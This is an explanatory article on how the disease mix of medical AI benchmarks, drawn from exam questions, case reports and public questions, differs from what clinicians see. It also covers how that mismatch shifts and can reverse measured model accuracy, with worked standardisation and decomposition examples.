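# Case mix in medical AI benchmarks: how over-representing rare and classic diseases affects measured performance

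## What is case mix, and why do medical tests favour rare and classic diseases?

Case mix is the proportion of each disease, level of severity and degree of typicality in a set of medical cases. It matters in medical AI because researchers evaluate diagnostic models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. A model's accuracy depends partly on which cases are in the benchmark.

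General practice and medical journals can have very different case mixes. *Physical examination performed by general practitioners in 5 community health service institutions* covers 682 consultations in Beijing. Cough made up 16.2% of patients' new symptoms and throat complaints 13.0%, while high blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease, blood-fat disorders and diabetes made up 87% of the chronic problems. The long-running case series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* features a different sort of patient. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2024) quotes two of the series' diagnoses from 2021: a pregnancy-associated heart attack, probably from a tear in a coronary artery, and a staphylococcal infection of the blood and of a vascular graft. Proto (2022) describes an earlier case from the series, about conjoined twins.

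### Prevalence, incidence and encounter share

A case mix can only be judged against a target population, meaning the patients in a named setting to whom a test result should apply. Patients' reasons for visiting differ even within primary care. In Recife, Brazil, 15.7% of 478 patients came in for musculoskeletal pain, 10.4% for headache and 8% for abdominal pain, according to *Main reasons for medical consultations in family healthcare units*. Coughs came first on the Beijing list.

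How common a disease is can be measured by its prevalence or its incidence. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the disease at a given time. Incidence is the number of new cases over a period, usually a year. How the two compare depends on how long the disease lasts. A two-week infection that affects 26 in every 1,000 people each year has a prevalence of only 1 per 1,000 on an average day (26 × 2/52), while a lifelong condition with a far lower incidence can reach a higher prevalence as cases accumulate.

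A disease's encounter share is the share of visits or admissions in a setting that are due to it, so it measures how often doctors there see the disease. A patient who comes back every month for blood pressure tablets counts once towards prevalence but twelve times a year towards encounter share. A benchmark meant to reflect a clinic's work should therefore match encounter share, for which prevalence is a rough substitute.

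Even a disease's share of encounters depends on what one counts. *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China* covers 1,100 visits to 11 doctors. Circulatory disease accounted for 1.1% of patients' reasons for coming but 33.5% of recorded health problems, presumably because many of these patients came for a repeat prescription, which accounted for 38.9% of reasons.

Cases of a single disease also vary in severity and typicality, and the range of this variation is called the disease's spectrum. A classic presentation is a case with the full set of signs that textbooks list. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps to develop the US medical licensing exam, describes the classic presentation of one kind of heart failure in its *Item-Writing Guide* (2021): breathlessness on exertion that improves with rest, waking at night short of breath and having to sit up, swollen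 feet, and no chest pain. Many people with heart failure have only some of these features, or also have a lung disease that could explain the same symptoms. Two test sets with equal numbers of heart failure cases can therefore have quite different case mixes.

### What counts as rare

Legal definitions of a rare disease vary. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) give the two best-known in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 covers disorders that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. That was 86 per 100,000 at the time, but population growth has since lowered it to about 60. The EU's limit, set in 1999, is 50 per 100,000, or 1 person in 2,000. *Epidemiology of Rare Hereditary Diseases in the European Part of Russia* gives Russia's limit as 1 in 10,000.

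The share of a benchmark's cases reported as rare depends partly on which list of rare diseases the researchers used. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a radiology benchmark that classifies its English teaching cases by an American catalogue of rare disorders and its Chinese hospital cases by the Chinese government's directory.

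Each rare disease affects few people, but together they are common. Reese and colleagues estimate that there are over 10,000 rare diseases and that between 3.5% and 8% of people have one. The lower part of that range has better support. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues added up prevalence figures for 3,585 diseases in Orphanet, a European catalogue, and arrived at 3.5% to 5.9% of people. They left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, which epidemiologists describe by incidence, so the true total is probably higher. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* gives a figure of 4.8%, based on the same catalogue.

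The widely quoted estimate that 6 to 8% of people have a rare disease is less well supported. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues traced it through French documents of the early 1990s to American publications, whose source gave no analysis to support its estimates. *Rare versus common diseases* reaches 6.38% by summing measured prevalences, but it combines prevalence at birth with prevalence in the living population, which are different quantities.

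Most rare-disease patients have one of a small number of diseases. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed, 149, or about 4%, account for roughly four-fifths of all rare-disease patients, while 84.5% of the diseases each affect fewer than one person in a million. On these figures, a general practice with 2,000 patients would have between 70 and 118 with a rare disease, but only one such practice in 500 would have a patient with any given one-in-a-million disease. A test set with one case from each of several thousand rare diseases would therefore misrepresent rare-disease patients, and patients in general even more.

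### Where benchmark cases come from

Researchers take their cases from exam questions, published teaching cases and hospital records. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years. Of these papers, 60% tested their models on public benchmarks made from exams, and 40% used hospital data.

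The exam benchmark they met most often was MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled it from multiple-choice questions in three languages. Of these, 12,723 are in English, and 1,273 of the English ones form the test set. *MedMASLab* (2026) still uses MedQA, relying mainly on the US part. Jin and colleagues say that they included mock tests as well as real ones, and their appendix shows that they scraped the US questions from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. The usual description of the US part as questions from the US licensing exam is therefore slightly inaccurate. The websites run item banks, which are collections of questions that students or examiners use to put together tests. MedQA's case mix therefore reflects what the licensing authorities intended only indirectly.

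Teaching cases are written up because they are instructive. The best known are the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1924; there are nearly 7,000 of them, according to Proto. In radiology, *MedExpMem* (2026) describes Eurorad as a peer-reviewed collection under the European Society of Radiology with over 10,000 cases, each with a history, images, a diagnosis and a list of plausible alternatives. Reese and colleagues found 23 earlier studies that tested language models on diagnosis from text, with an average of 104 cases each. Many of those cases came from journal series and quizzes of this kind.

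Hospital records are the natural source of routine cases, meaning cases from ordinary care that nobody picked for their teaching value, but they are not necessarily representative. Hospital patients are sicker than general practice patients, and benchmark makers often mix or filter the records. The dataset behind *RareAlert* (2026) pools records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with published case reports that its makers found by searching for rare diseases by name. After screening, 38,737 of its 158,666 cases (24%) are rare. For the bilingual benchmark, radiologists drew the Chinese hospital cases at random from daily practice, but they took 40 from each of nine subspecialties, so breast imaging gets the same weight as chest imaging regardless of the department's workload.

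### How examiners choose

An exam starts from a blueprint, a table of how many questions each topic gets. NBME's illustration for a heart exam has ten questions on ischaemic heart disease, six on hypertension, four on one type of heart failure and two on another. Somebody has to decide those numbers, and Naidoo (2023), in *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions*, gives a recipe. Score each condition from 1 to 3 for frequency, where 3 means that doctors see it daily to weekly and 1 means less than once in three months. Score it from 1 to 4 for its implication for health, where 4 is immediately life-threatening and 1 is trivial. Multiply the two to get an "impact factor". Then:

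questions on a topic = total questions × (topic's impact factor ÷ sum of all impact factors)

Naidoo works this through for the surgical topics in a family medicine exam, with 20 questions to share out and impact factors that sum to 163. Four of the 32 topics show how it behaves:

| Condition | Frequency (1–3) | Implication (1–4) | Impact factor | Share of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.47 |
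| Abscess | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Aneurysm | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Haemorrhoids | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.37 |

Aneurysms rank above haemorrhoids, although a family doctor sees haemorrhoids every week and an aneurysm a few times a year at most. This ranking is deliberate, because missing an aneurysm can kill the patient. The frequency scale has a less visible effect. It stops at 3, so a condition seen every working day scores only three times as much as one seen once a quarter, even though it is about 60 times as common.

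One can estimate the size of the distortion from Naidoo's own bands. Six of the 32 topics have a frequency score of 1, and together they hold 19 of the 163 points, or 12% of the exam's weight. If a doctor sees each of those six at most four times a year, each of the 15 top-band topics at least 50 times and each of the 11 in between at least four times, the six make up no more than about 3% of encounters with the listed conditions. So a sensible formula, which nobody designed to favour the exotic, gives uncommon problems at least four times their encounter share. (In a paper of only 20 questions rounding hides this, because none of the six earns a whole question. A benchmark as large as MedQA has room for all of them.)

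The next step is to write the question. The candidate usually reads a short case, called a vignette, and picks the single best answer from a list. The wrong options may be partly right, so the vignette must include enough specific clues to make one option clearly the best. NBME also requires that a candidate who knows the subject can usually name the answer without seeing the options.

The findings in a vignette must make the intended answer the most likely diagnosis, which pushes writers towards classic presentations, especially when the disease is rare. Suppose that, for a given complaint, disease A is 200 times as common as disease B. For B to be the most likely diagnosis, the findings must be more than 200 times as likely in a patient with B as in a patient with A. One or two vague symptoms are not enough, so the writer adds textbook signs until B becomes more likely than A. WebPath's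 *Test Taking Skills*, part of an online pathology tutorial at the University of Utah, notes that a good question on a rare disease is hard to write because the text must include so much highly specific information. Its example of a common problem describes only a tired old man with an enlarged prostate and a blood test that points to kidney failure.

One of the two sample questions that Jin and colleagues print from MedQA fits the pattern. A 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes, and on the same side a stiff leg with an abnormal reflex of the foot. That combination of signs is the textbook picture of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a rare and fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and the question goes on to ask for an associated gene. (The other sample is a common urinary infection, chlamydia.)

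NBME also advises question writers against the obvious remedy of copying real patients. It says actual cases are useful for ideas but often have atypical features that confuse candidates. It recommends very typical features and classic symptoms for first-year students, and says candidates for a specialist certificate can cope with some atypical features. Examiners therefore adjust how typical the cases are to the candidate's level, and most of MedQA's US questions imitate an exam for people early in their careers.

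Examiners also use statistics to select questions after the exam. Naidoo recommends that between 30% and 80% of candidates should get a question right, and that a panel should review any question outside that range. Naidoo lists familiar content as one reason a question can be too easy. A plain vignette of a common illness has this problem, so the panel may well make it harder or drop it.

Item writers reply that good exams do not dwell on rare diseases, and WebPath tells students that it is a trap to think otherwise. NBME instructs item writers to focus on "common or potentially catastrophic problems" and to avoid "zebras", medical slang for exotic diagnoses. WebPath explains that a rare disease appears because it illustrates a mechanism well or because a doctor must not miss it, as with inhalational anthrax, which a Florida physician recognised in 2001 without having seen a case before.

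The reply is fair about intentions, and it refutes the idea that exams are quizzes about curiosities. But it does little to change the case mix, because many rare diseases are "potentially catastrophic". NBME's own model question is about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse the breathing muscles, and its vignette includes the classic recent infection, symmetrical weakness and missing reflexes. An exam can also avoid exotic diseases and still contain only classic cases of ordinary ones. The next section presents measurements of how far real question sets differ from practice.

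### How journals choose

Journal editors don't claim that the cases they publish are a representative sample of medicine. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital who want a patient included in the Case Records fill in a form titled *Proposal for NEJM CPC (Case Records of MGH)*. They describe the major teaching points, then tick boxes for any novel features: a disease that is rare, new or an emerging infection; a new diagnostic tool; or a novel treatment. An ordinary case of pneumonia that cleared up with ordinary antibiotics would not fit any of these boxes.

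eScholarship's *Case Reports*, a page of submission criteria on the University of California's publishing platform, is more exact about what editors want: common presentations of important rare conditions, or important unusual presentations of common problems. Cross rare and common with typical and unusual and there are four kinds of case. These criteria ask for two of them and leave out the common disease with its common presentation, which is most of what doctors see. Eurorad works in much the same spirit. European Radiology's *Submission Guidelines* send case reports there on the grounds that it welcomes "interesting and educational" ones, and 45.6% of the Eurorad cases in the bilingual benchmark are rare diseases, according to the dataset page for *RadM-Bench*, as its makers call it.

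The need for a definite diagnosis also affects which cases are chosen. Cases in the Massachusetts series end with a pathologist's report that settles the diagnosis. In *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences*, Niebyl (1967) reviewed all 345 cases published in 1922, 1942 and 1962 and found that the pathologist could show a physical lesion in at least 96% of each year's cases. Niebyl considered this the main bias of the series. A tension headache or a cough that clears up on its own gives the pathologist nothing to examine, so the series leaves out such cases however common they are.

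Niebyl also noted that the physician who discusses the case "cannot rely on probability alone", because uncommon disorders may come up as often as common ones. Leaning towards the common explanation, which is usually right in a clinic, is therefore a handicap in the Case Records. The series' editors knew the exercise was unusual and accepted that. Benjamin Castleman, one of them, wrote in 1960 that an instructive analysis mattered more than the right diagnosis, in a passage that Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* reproduces. He also thought truly esoteric diagnoses were rare in the series, which is somewhat at odds with the novelty boxes on the hospital's form. A benchmark that scores models on these cases counts only the diagnosis, which Castleman considered less important.

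Benchmark makers can skew the case mix further. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) started from 8,067 Eurorad cases, which Eurorad's editors had already selected, and dropped questions that a model could solve from the text alone, to reduce the risk that models had already seen the answers. This also removes cases in which the history reveals the diagnosis.

Exams and journals both favour rare diseases, but they differ in how typical their cases are. An exam question needs a presentation clear enough to have one best answer, while journals readily publish common diseases with unusual presentations. If a model is good at matching textbook descriptions, exam questions would raise its score and journal cases would lower it.

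### The inference behind a human exam

This doesn't trouble medical educators much, because nobody takes an exam score as the percentage of patients a doctor will diagnose correctly. NBME describes the purpose of a test as an inference from the questions on the paper to the larger domain from which the writers drew them. Testing human candidates also involves an assumption, usually unspoken, that a doctor who knows uncommon diseases also knows common ones. This is reasonable for people, because someone who can recognise Guillain-Barré syndrome from a few lines of text has almost certainly spent years seeing patients with backache and bronchitis. Researchers have also compared exam scores with doctors' later careers.

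A language model learns from text rather than from years of clinical experience, and the amount of text about a disease does not follow the number of people who have it. *RareAlert* used the Orphanet catalogue of rare diseases to collect 268,087 cases from published reports, a very large literature for conditions that most doctors will never see. A model trained on such text could plausibly be strong on rare syndromes and weaker on the vague, half-typical complaints that are common in clinics. It could also be best at common conditions, as doctors ordinarily are. Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that licensing exams serve the same purpose for language models as for people. They propose testing this by taking the questions a model answers correctly, finding real patients whose care called for the same knowledge, and checking how many of those cases the model gets right.

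## How far do benchmarks depart from the diseases that doctors see?

A small number of diagnoses make up most of ordinary practice, so a test that covers many diseases about equally necessarily departs from it. *MedSynth* (2025), which describes a set of artificial doctor–patient conversations for training models, reports the number of US insurance claims for each of about 55,000 diagnosis codes in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. Four codes appear on more than 10 million claims each, another 112 appear on between 1 million and 10 million each, and 40,973 appear on fewer than 1,000 each.

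These bands allow a rough estimate of how claims are distributed. If the average code sits at the geometric midpoint of its band (about 320,000 claims for the band from 100,000 to 1 million), then the 1,150 or so most common codes, 2% of the list, account for about four-fifths of all claims. The rarest three-quarters of the codes can account for at most 12%. Claims track visits, so these figures are closer to encounter share than to prevalence.

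MedSynth contains five generated conversations for each of the 2,000 most frequent diagnosis codes, so a code with over 10 million claims gets as many conversations as one with fewer than 100,000. This was meant to keep common diseases from dominating the training data. In a test set, the same choice would make each patient with the rarer diagnosis count over 100 times as much as each patient with the common one.

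### A recertification exam for internists

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies US specialists in adult medicine, who must pass further exams to stay certified. Some of these doctors doubted that the questions resembled their work, and ABIM's researchers checked. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Content on the American Board of Internal Medicine*, sorted 3,461 questions from the 2010 to 2013 exams into 186 categories, such as diabetes, ischaemic heart disease and liver disease. They calculated each category's share of the questions, then used national surveys to calculate its share of the main diagnoses at 13,832 visits to general internists' offices and, separately, in 108,472 hospital stays.

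They called a category concordant if its share of questions was within 0.74 percentage points of its share of office visits or within 0.51 points of its share of hospital stays. Each threshold is half the standard deviation of the categories' shares of practice. By this definition, 69% of the questions were in concordant categories. The figure falls to 58% if only office visits count and to 42% if only hospital stays do.

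The thresholds are generous, with a tolerance of 0.74 percentage points when the average of the 186 categories has only about 0.5% of visits. A disease that no internist ever saw could have 25 questions and still count as concordant, and the average category has only 18.6. Sixty such diseases with 18 questions each would fill 31% of the exam, and every category could still be concordant. The method can therefore detect a large excess on one topic but not small excesses across many topics, which is the pattern that over-representing rare diseases would produce. The discordant questions do come from large categories. Healio's *ABIM IM-MOC examinations concordant with practice* (2017) reports 1,072 of them in 28 categories, an average of 38 per category.

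The either-or rule also hides a very large gap for high blood pressure, which was the main diagnosis at 13.87% of office visits but the subject of only 1.91% of questions, according to The Hospitalist's *ABIM recertification needs better evidence*. Gray and colleagues classed it as concordant because it accounted for 1.84% of hospital stays. If the exams had followed office visits, they would have contained about 480 questions on high blood pressure instead of about 66.

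Marianne Green, a co-author of the study and an ABIM board member, gave two examples of conditions that the exam tests more often than internists see them: vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in a statement from ABIM (2017), and pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, in Northwestern Medicine News' *Investigating relevance of internal medicine recertification exam* (2017). Green defends this by arguing that doctors rated many such conditions as extremely important and that Gray and colleagues measured only frequency.

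ABIM's researchers also had reasons for not adding questions on common conditions. They thought that treatment guidelines for these conditions were widely known and that further questions would repeat each other. Similarly, Andrea Paul, the medical officer of an exam-preparation company, told The Hospitalist that doctors keep up their knowledge of common problems by treating them every day. These are fair reasons for a human exam, but they don't justify copying the exam's proportions in a benchmark, because a language model doesn't maintain its knowledge through daily practice.

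The study has several weaknesses as a measure of practice. I.M. Matters' *Study evaluates concordance between internal medicine MOC exam and common office* (2017) notes that the hospital data cover only 2010 and do not link stays to the doctor's specialty, so some of those patients were presumably never treated by an internist. Gray and colleagues counted only the main diagnosis, so high blood pressure goes uncounted when a patient who has it comes in about a sore knee. All the authors worked for ABIM or had ties to it, and the accompanying editorial asked for independent researchers to repeat the work.

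ABIM now adjusts the exam's content using visit data and doctors' ratings, and limits topics that doctors rate as infrequent. The current version is probably closer to practice than the one Gray and colleagues studied.

### Rheumatology questions in Spain

Broad categories can hide differences within a specialty. For *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, Madrid-García, Rosales-Rosado and colleagues (2023) collected rheumatology questions from 14 years of the exam that Spanish medical graduates take to enter specialist training. They excluded questions with images and those that the health ministry had invalidated, then labelled each of the remaining 143 with the disease it was about. The table compares their counts with the blueprint that ABIM publishes for its rheumatology exam, which doctors take after finishing specialist training.

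| Topic | Spanish exam, questions | Spanish exam, share | US rheumatology exam, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis | 23 | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Bone metabolism | 20 | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Lupus | 16 | 11.2% | 9% |
| Spondyloarthritis | 14 | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 12 | 8.4% | 13% |
| Gout and other crystal arthritis | 9 | 6.3% | 5% |
| Osteoarthritis | among 30 "others" | not listed separately | 5%, with related disorders |

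The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project on how common major diseases are, estimated that about 595 million people, or 7.6% of the world's population, had osteoarthritis in 2020, and about 17.6 million, or 0.2%, had rheumatoid arthritis. Vasculitis is a family of diseases with no single agreed figure, but estimates for its main adult forms in Europe are in the tens of cases per 100,000 people. Rheumatoid arthritis is therefore several times as common as vasculitis, yet it has about half as many questions in the Spanish exam.

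The mismatch is much larger for osteoarthritis. About 34 times as many people worldwide have osteoarthritis as rheumatoid arthritis, so an exam with 12 questions on rheumatoid arthritis would need about 400 on osteoarthritis to match prevalence. The Spanish count groups osteoarthritis under "others" with fibromyalgia, sarcoidosis and several more conditions. Scleroderma, the smallest topic listed separately, has eight questions, so osteoarthritis presumably has fewer.

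Some of this could be due to chance or the method. If examiners had been equally likely to pick vasculitis and rheumatoid arthritis, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would still occur about one time in eleven. Leaving out the image questions may also have removed some on osteoarthritis, which doctors often assess with an X-ray. But these effects are far too small to explain a shortfall of several hundred questions.

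The US blueprint reverses the order of the two rarer diseases, with 13% for rheumatoid arthritis and 8.5% for vasculitis, so even the ranking of topics depends on which exam a benchmark maker uses. Osteoarthritis has a small share in both exams. That is easier to defend in the US exam, because general practitioners look after most people with osteoarthritis and rheumatologists see a lot of rheumatoid arthritis. The Spanish exam is for graduates who have not yet chosen a specialty, and many of them will see far more osteoarthritis than vasculitis.

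### What the AI benchmarks contain

No one appears to have published a disease-by-disease comparison of MedQA, the most used exam benchmark, with data on doctors' visits or disease burden. The closest work is an experiment by Alaa and colleagues, who reduced MedQA questions and real clinical notes to terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard medical vocabulary, and compared the two sets. They found that MedQA covers a range of real clinical situations but has disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Real patients' records also contain far more concepts per case, many irrelevant to the decision at hand.

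That experiment concerns which concepts occur, not how often each disease appears. A benchmark could cover every concept in a clinic's notes and still have ten questions on vasculitis for each one on high blood pressure. The evidence on MedQA's disease mix is therefore indirect, and comes from how examiners choose questions and from counts of other exams. A direct count would be easy, since the English test set has only 1,273 questions. But it would be coarse, because a test set that matched the mix of visits would have only about one question on a disease that accounts for 0.1% of them.

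Some newer question sets have labels for how common each disease is. *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge* (2024) describes EBMQA, a set of 105,222 questions. Of these, 36,653 are labelled as high-prevalence, 22,139 as moderate-prevalence and 2,531 as low-prevalence. Low-prevalence questions are thus only 4% of those with a label, but that share reflects the choice of cutoffs more than the mix of diseases. The median prevalence is 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the EU's upper limit for a rare disease, so many of the "high" and "moderate" questions must be about diseases that count as rare under EU law.

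Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks from 2018 to mid-2025. They chose older benchmarks by number of citations, and recent ones by where they appeared or because they covered a new kind of task. They recorded which chapters of ICD-11, the current International Classification of Diseases, each benchmark covers. The most benchmarks covered diseases of the muscles, joints and connective tissue (16), followed by skin diseases (15), respiratory diseases (14) and tumours (13). Few covered mental disorders or diseases of the blood and immune system. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the available data, since there are plenty of public images of joints, skin, lungs and tumours, whereas psychiatry relies on interviews and questionnaires that are hard to standardise.

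These numbers are easy to overinterpret. They are counts of benchmarks, so a benchmark with one question on eczema adds as much to the skin total as one with a thousand. The chapters are also very broad, and the one for muscles and joints includes both osteoarthritis and rheumatoid arthritis. Nor does the ranking clearly conflict with practice, since the most common complaint was musculoskeletal pain in the Recife clinics and cough in the Beijing ones. The counts do support the claim that benchmarks neglect some conditions, and Chen and colleagues point out that many of these bring large numbers of patients to clinics. Depression and anxiety are clear examples.

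They also judged 37 of the 56 benchmarks to be insufficiently diverse or representative. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers checked them against public documents. Missing information scored zero, so some of the 37 may be more diverse or representative than their scores suggest.

Benchmarks made from published case reports show the excess of rare disease most clearly. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built MedR-Bench from such reports, and 656 of its 1,453 cases (45%) involve rare diseases, almost the same share as among the Eurorad cases in RadM-Bench. Relative to the prevalence of 3.5% to 5.9% given earlier, MedR-Bench over-represents rare diseases roughly 8 to 13 times. The excess is probably smaller relative to medical visits, because people with serious rare diseases see doctors more often than most people do. Chen and colleagues list MedR-Bench among their 42 "clinical"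 benchmarks, a category they define by its use of real-world data, even though journals selected its cases for publication.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a second round of selection can flatten the mix further. The team collected case reports that journals had published in the first half of 2025 and sorted them into 72 clusters of related diseases. They aimed to select 30 cases from each cluster and keep 20 after checks by models and 239 doctors. The final set has 1,407 cases. Within each cluster, they tried to include as many different diseases as possible, to "mitigate the overrepresentation of common conditions". A cluster therefore gets about 20 cases whether it fills a tenth of a clinic's appointments or a thousandth. Tumours alone make up 19.8% of the final set.

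Wang and colleagues call the sample "balanced and representative", but drawing equal numbers from each cluster balanced it by making it less representative. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that case reports contain a higher proportion of rare conditions, and they had clinicians mark every case as rare or common so that they could score the two groups separately. They also argue that no universal reference distribution exists, since patients differ between regions, specialties and levels of care. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that every distribution suits a given clinic equally well.

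### Questions from the public

Benchmarks for chatbots that answer the public's questions depart from practice in a different way. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks. The questions came from web searches, an online forum where doctors reply, simulated chatbot conversations and fitness tracker data. A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled most of them by topic, purpose and type of user. Two doctors checked a sample of 80 and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

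They compared the purposes of the questions with the main reasons for visits to US doctors' offices:

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms or problems | 24.2% | 24% |
| General health education | 29.3% | no equivalent |

Diabetes appears in 1.3% of the questions, obesity in 0.2%, and high blood pressure in 0.7%, an even smaller share than in the internists' exam. General education, rather than rare diseases, takes up much of the space, and fitness-tracker data appear in 17.7% of the questions. Even without the tracker questions, chronic disease management would make up at most about 7%. A benchmark can therefore misrepresent ordinary care without including rare diseases, so counting its rare diseases would not reveal the problem.

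Rajkomar and colleagues describe the mix as "effectively inverted", which is too strong, because the share for new symptoms matches almost exactly. Office visits are also a doubtful standard for a chatbot, since someone with stable blood pressure has to see a doctor for a repeat prescription but may have nothing to ask a chatbot. The same paper cites an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly 20% concerned personal symptoms or managing a condition. The nearest categories in the benchmarks add up to 29.7%. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but by that standard the benchmarks have too much personal medicine.

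The age figures are also hard to compare, because typed questions often leave out the patient's age, which doctors' records always include. Only 4.6% of the questions explicitly concern people over 65 and 6.4% concern children, while Americans aged 65 and over visit doctors' offices about three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. Some of the 89% that the model labelled as adult were presumably from or about older people whose age wasn't mentioned.

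Other gaps exist whichever standard one uses. Malaria appears in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, although together they kill more than 1.8 million people a year. Text copied from medical records, such as a discharge summary, appears in 0.6% of questions. Suicidal thoughts come up in 73 questions, of which 62 are forum posts and only nine are in the newer benchmarks of conversations and tracker data. With so few cases, a chatbot could handle all of them badly with little effect on its overall score.

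### From composition to performance

These counts show which topics the benchmarks cover, but not how typical the cases are. Rajkomar and colleagues say the benchmarks offer too little evidence to tell whether models do worse on the neglected topics. A skewed mix affects a model's score only if the model does better or worse on the over-represented diseases than on the rest, and that can vary from one model to another. Madrid-García and colleagues tested two models on their Spanish questions. The older one, ChatGPT, got 10 of the 23 vasculitis questions wrong and 3 of the 12 on rheumatoid arthritis, so the surplus of vasculitis may have lowered its score. But it did worst on crystal arthritis, getting 6 of 9 questions wrong. That topic includes gout, a common disease, so more questions on gout would probably have lowered its score too. GPT-4 got all nine crystal arthritis questions right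 and missed three on vasculitis. With so few questions per disease, chance could explain the differences between diseases for both models.

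## How does the case mix change an accuracy figure?

A model's overall accuracy on a benchmark is a weighted average of its accuracy on each disease, and the weights are the diseases' shares of the cases:

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ = Σ sᵢaᵢ

Here sᵢ is disease i's share of the cases, aᵢ is the fraction of those cases the model gets right, and Σ means a sum over all k diseases. For example, on the Spanish rheumatology exam, ChatGPT got 13 of 23 vasculitis questions right (57%) and 9 of 12 on rheumatoid arthritis (75%), or 63% of the 35 questions together. If the numbers of questions on the two diseases had been swapped, the same two accuracies would have given 69%.

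Demographers faced this problem long ago, because a town with many old people has a high death rate even if its residents are healthy for their age. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace one remedy to the actuary Neison, who in January 1844 was responding to a proposal to compare districts by their average age at death. No two districts had the same age distribution, so Neison calculated what each district's average would have been with the capital's age distribution. The same calculation works for benchmarks, with diseases in place of age groups and accuracies in place of death rates.

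### How a ranking reverses

Suppose that two models sit the same tests, and that each model's accuracy on rare diseases and on common ones stays fixed. (The numbers are invented, but 45% is the share of rare-disease cases in MedR-Bench, and 5% is within the range of estimates for the share of people who have a rare disease.)

| | Accuracy on rare diseases | Accuracy on common diseases | Score if 45% of cases are rare | Score if 5% of cases are rare |
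|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 71% | 79% |

Model A leads by 3.5 percentage points on the first test and trails by 8.5 on the second. The two models tie when a third of the cases are rare, because A's 20-point lead on rare cases then offsets B's 10-point lead on twice as many common cases. The ranking can reverse only because A is better on rare diseases and B on common ones. If A were better on both, it would lead at any mix.

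The two scores also move in opposite directions. A model's rare-disease premium is its accuracy on rare diseases minus its accuracy on common ones in the same test set, which is +10 points for A and −20 for B. Raising the rare share from 5% to 45% therefore adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to A's score and takes 0.4 × 20 = 8 points from B's. Over-representing rare diseases raises a model's score if its premium is positive and lowers it if the premium is negative. With many diseases, the skew similarly raises the score if the model is more accurate, on average, on over-represented diseases than on under-represented ones.

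### Splitting the gap between benchmark and clinic

In practice, accuracy on each disease also changes between a benchmark and a clinic. Let bᵢ be a disease's share of the benchmark and pᵢ the model's accuracy on it there, and let cᵢ and qᵢ be the same quantities in the clinic. The gap between the two overall scores is Σ bᵢpᵢ − Σ cᵢqᵢ. To split it, one can add and subtract Σ cᵢpᵢ, the score that the model would get on the benchmark's cases if the diseases had the clinic's shares:

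gap = Σ (bᵢ − cᵢ)pᵢ + Σ cᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

The first sum is the mix part, in which the shares differ and the accuracies stay the same. The second is the within-disease part, in which the accuracies differ and the shares stay the same. But one could just as well add and subtract Σ bᵢqᵢ, the model's score in a clinic with the benchmark's shares:

gap = Σ (bᵢ − cᵢ)qᵢ + Σ bᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

Both equations are correct, but they can give very different answers. Model A scores 80% on rare diseases and 70% on common ones in the rare-heavy benchmark. Suppose it gets only 50% of rare cases and 60% of common ones right in a clinic where 5% of cases are rare. Its overall accuracy then falls 15 points, from 74.5% on the benchmark to 59.5% in the clinic.

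| Basis for the split | Mix part | Within-disease part |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracies, clinic shares | +4 | +11 |
| Clinic accuracies, benchmark shares | −4 | +19 |
| Averages of the two | 0 | +15 |

The mix part changes sign because rare diseases are the easier group on the benchmark but the harder group in the clinic. The last row uses a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which treats the two populations symmetrically. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which adds an interaction between shares and accuracies. With the clinic as the baseline, that version splits the 15 points into −4 for mix, +11 within diseases and +8 for the interaction.

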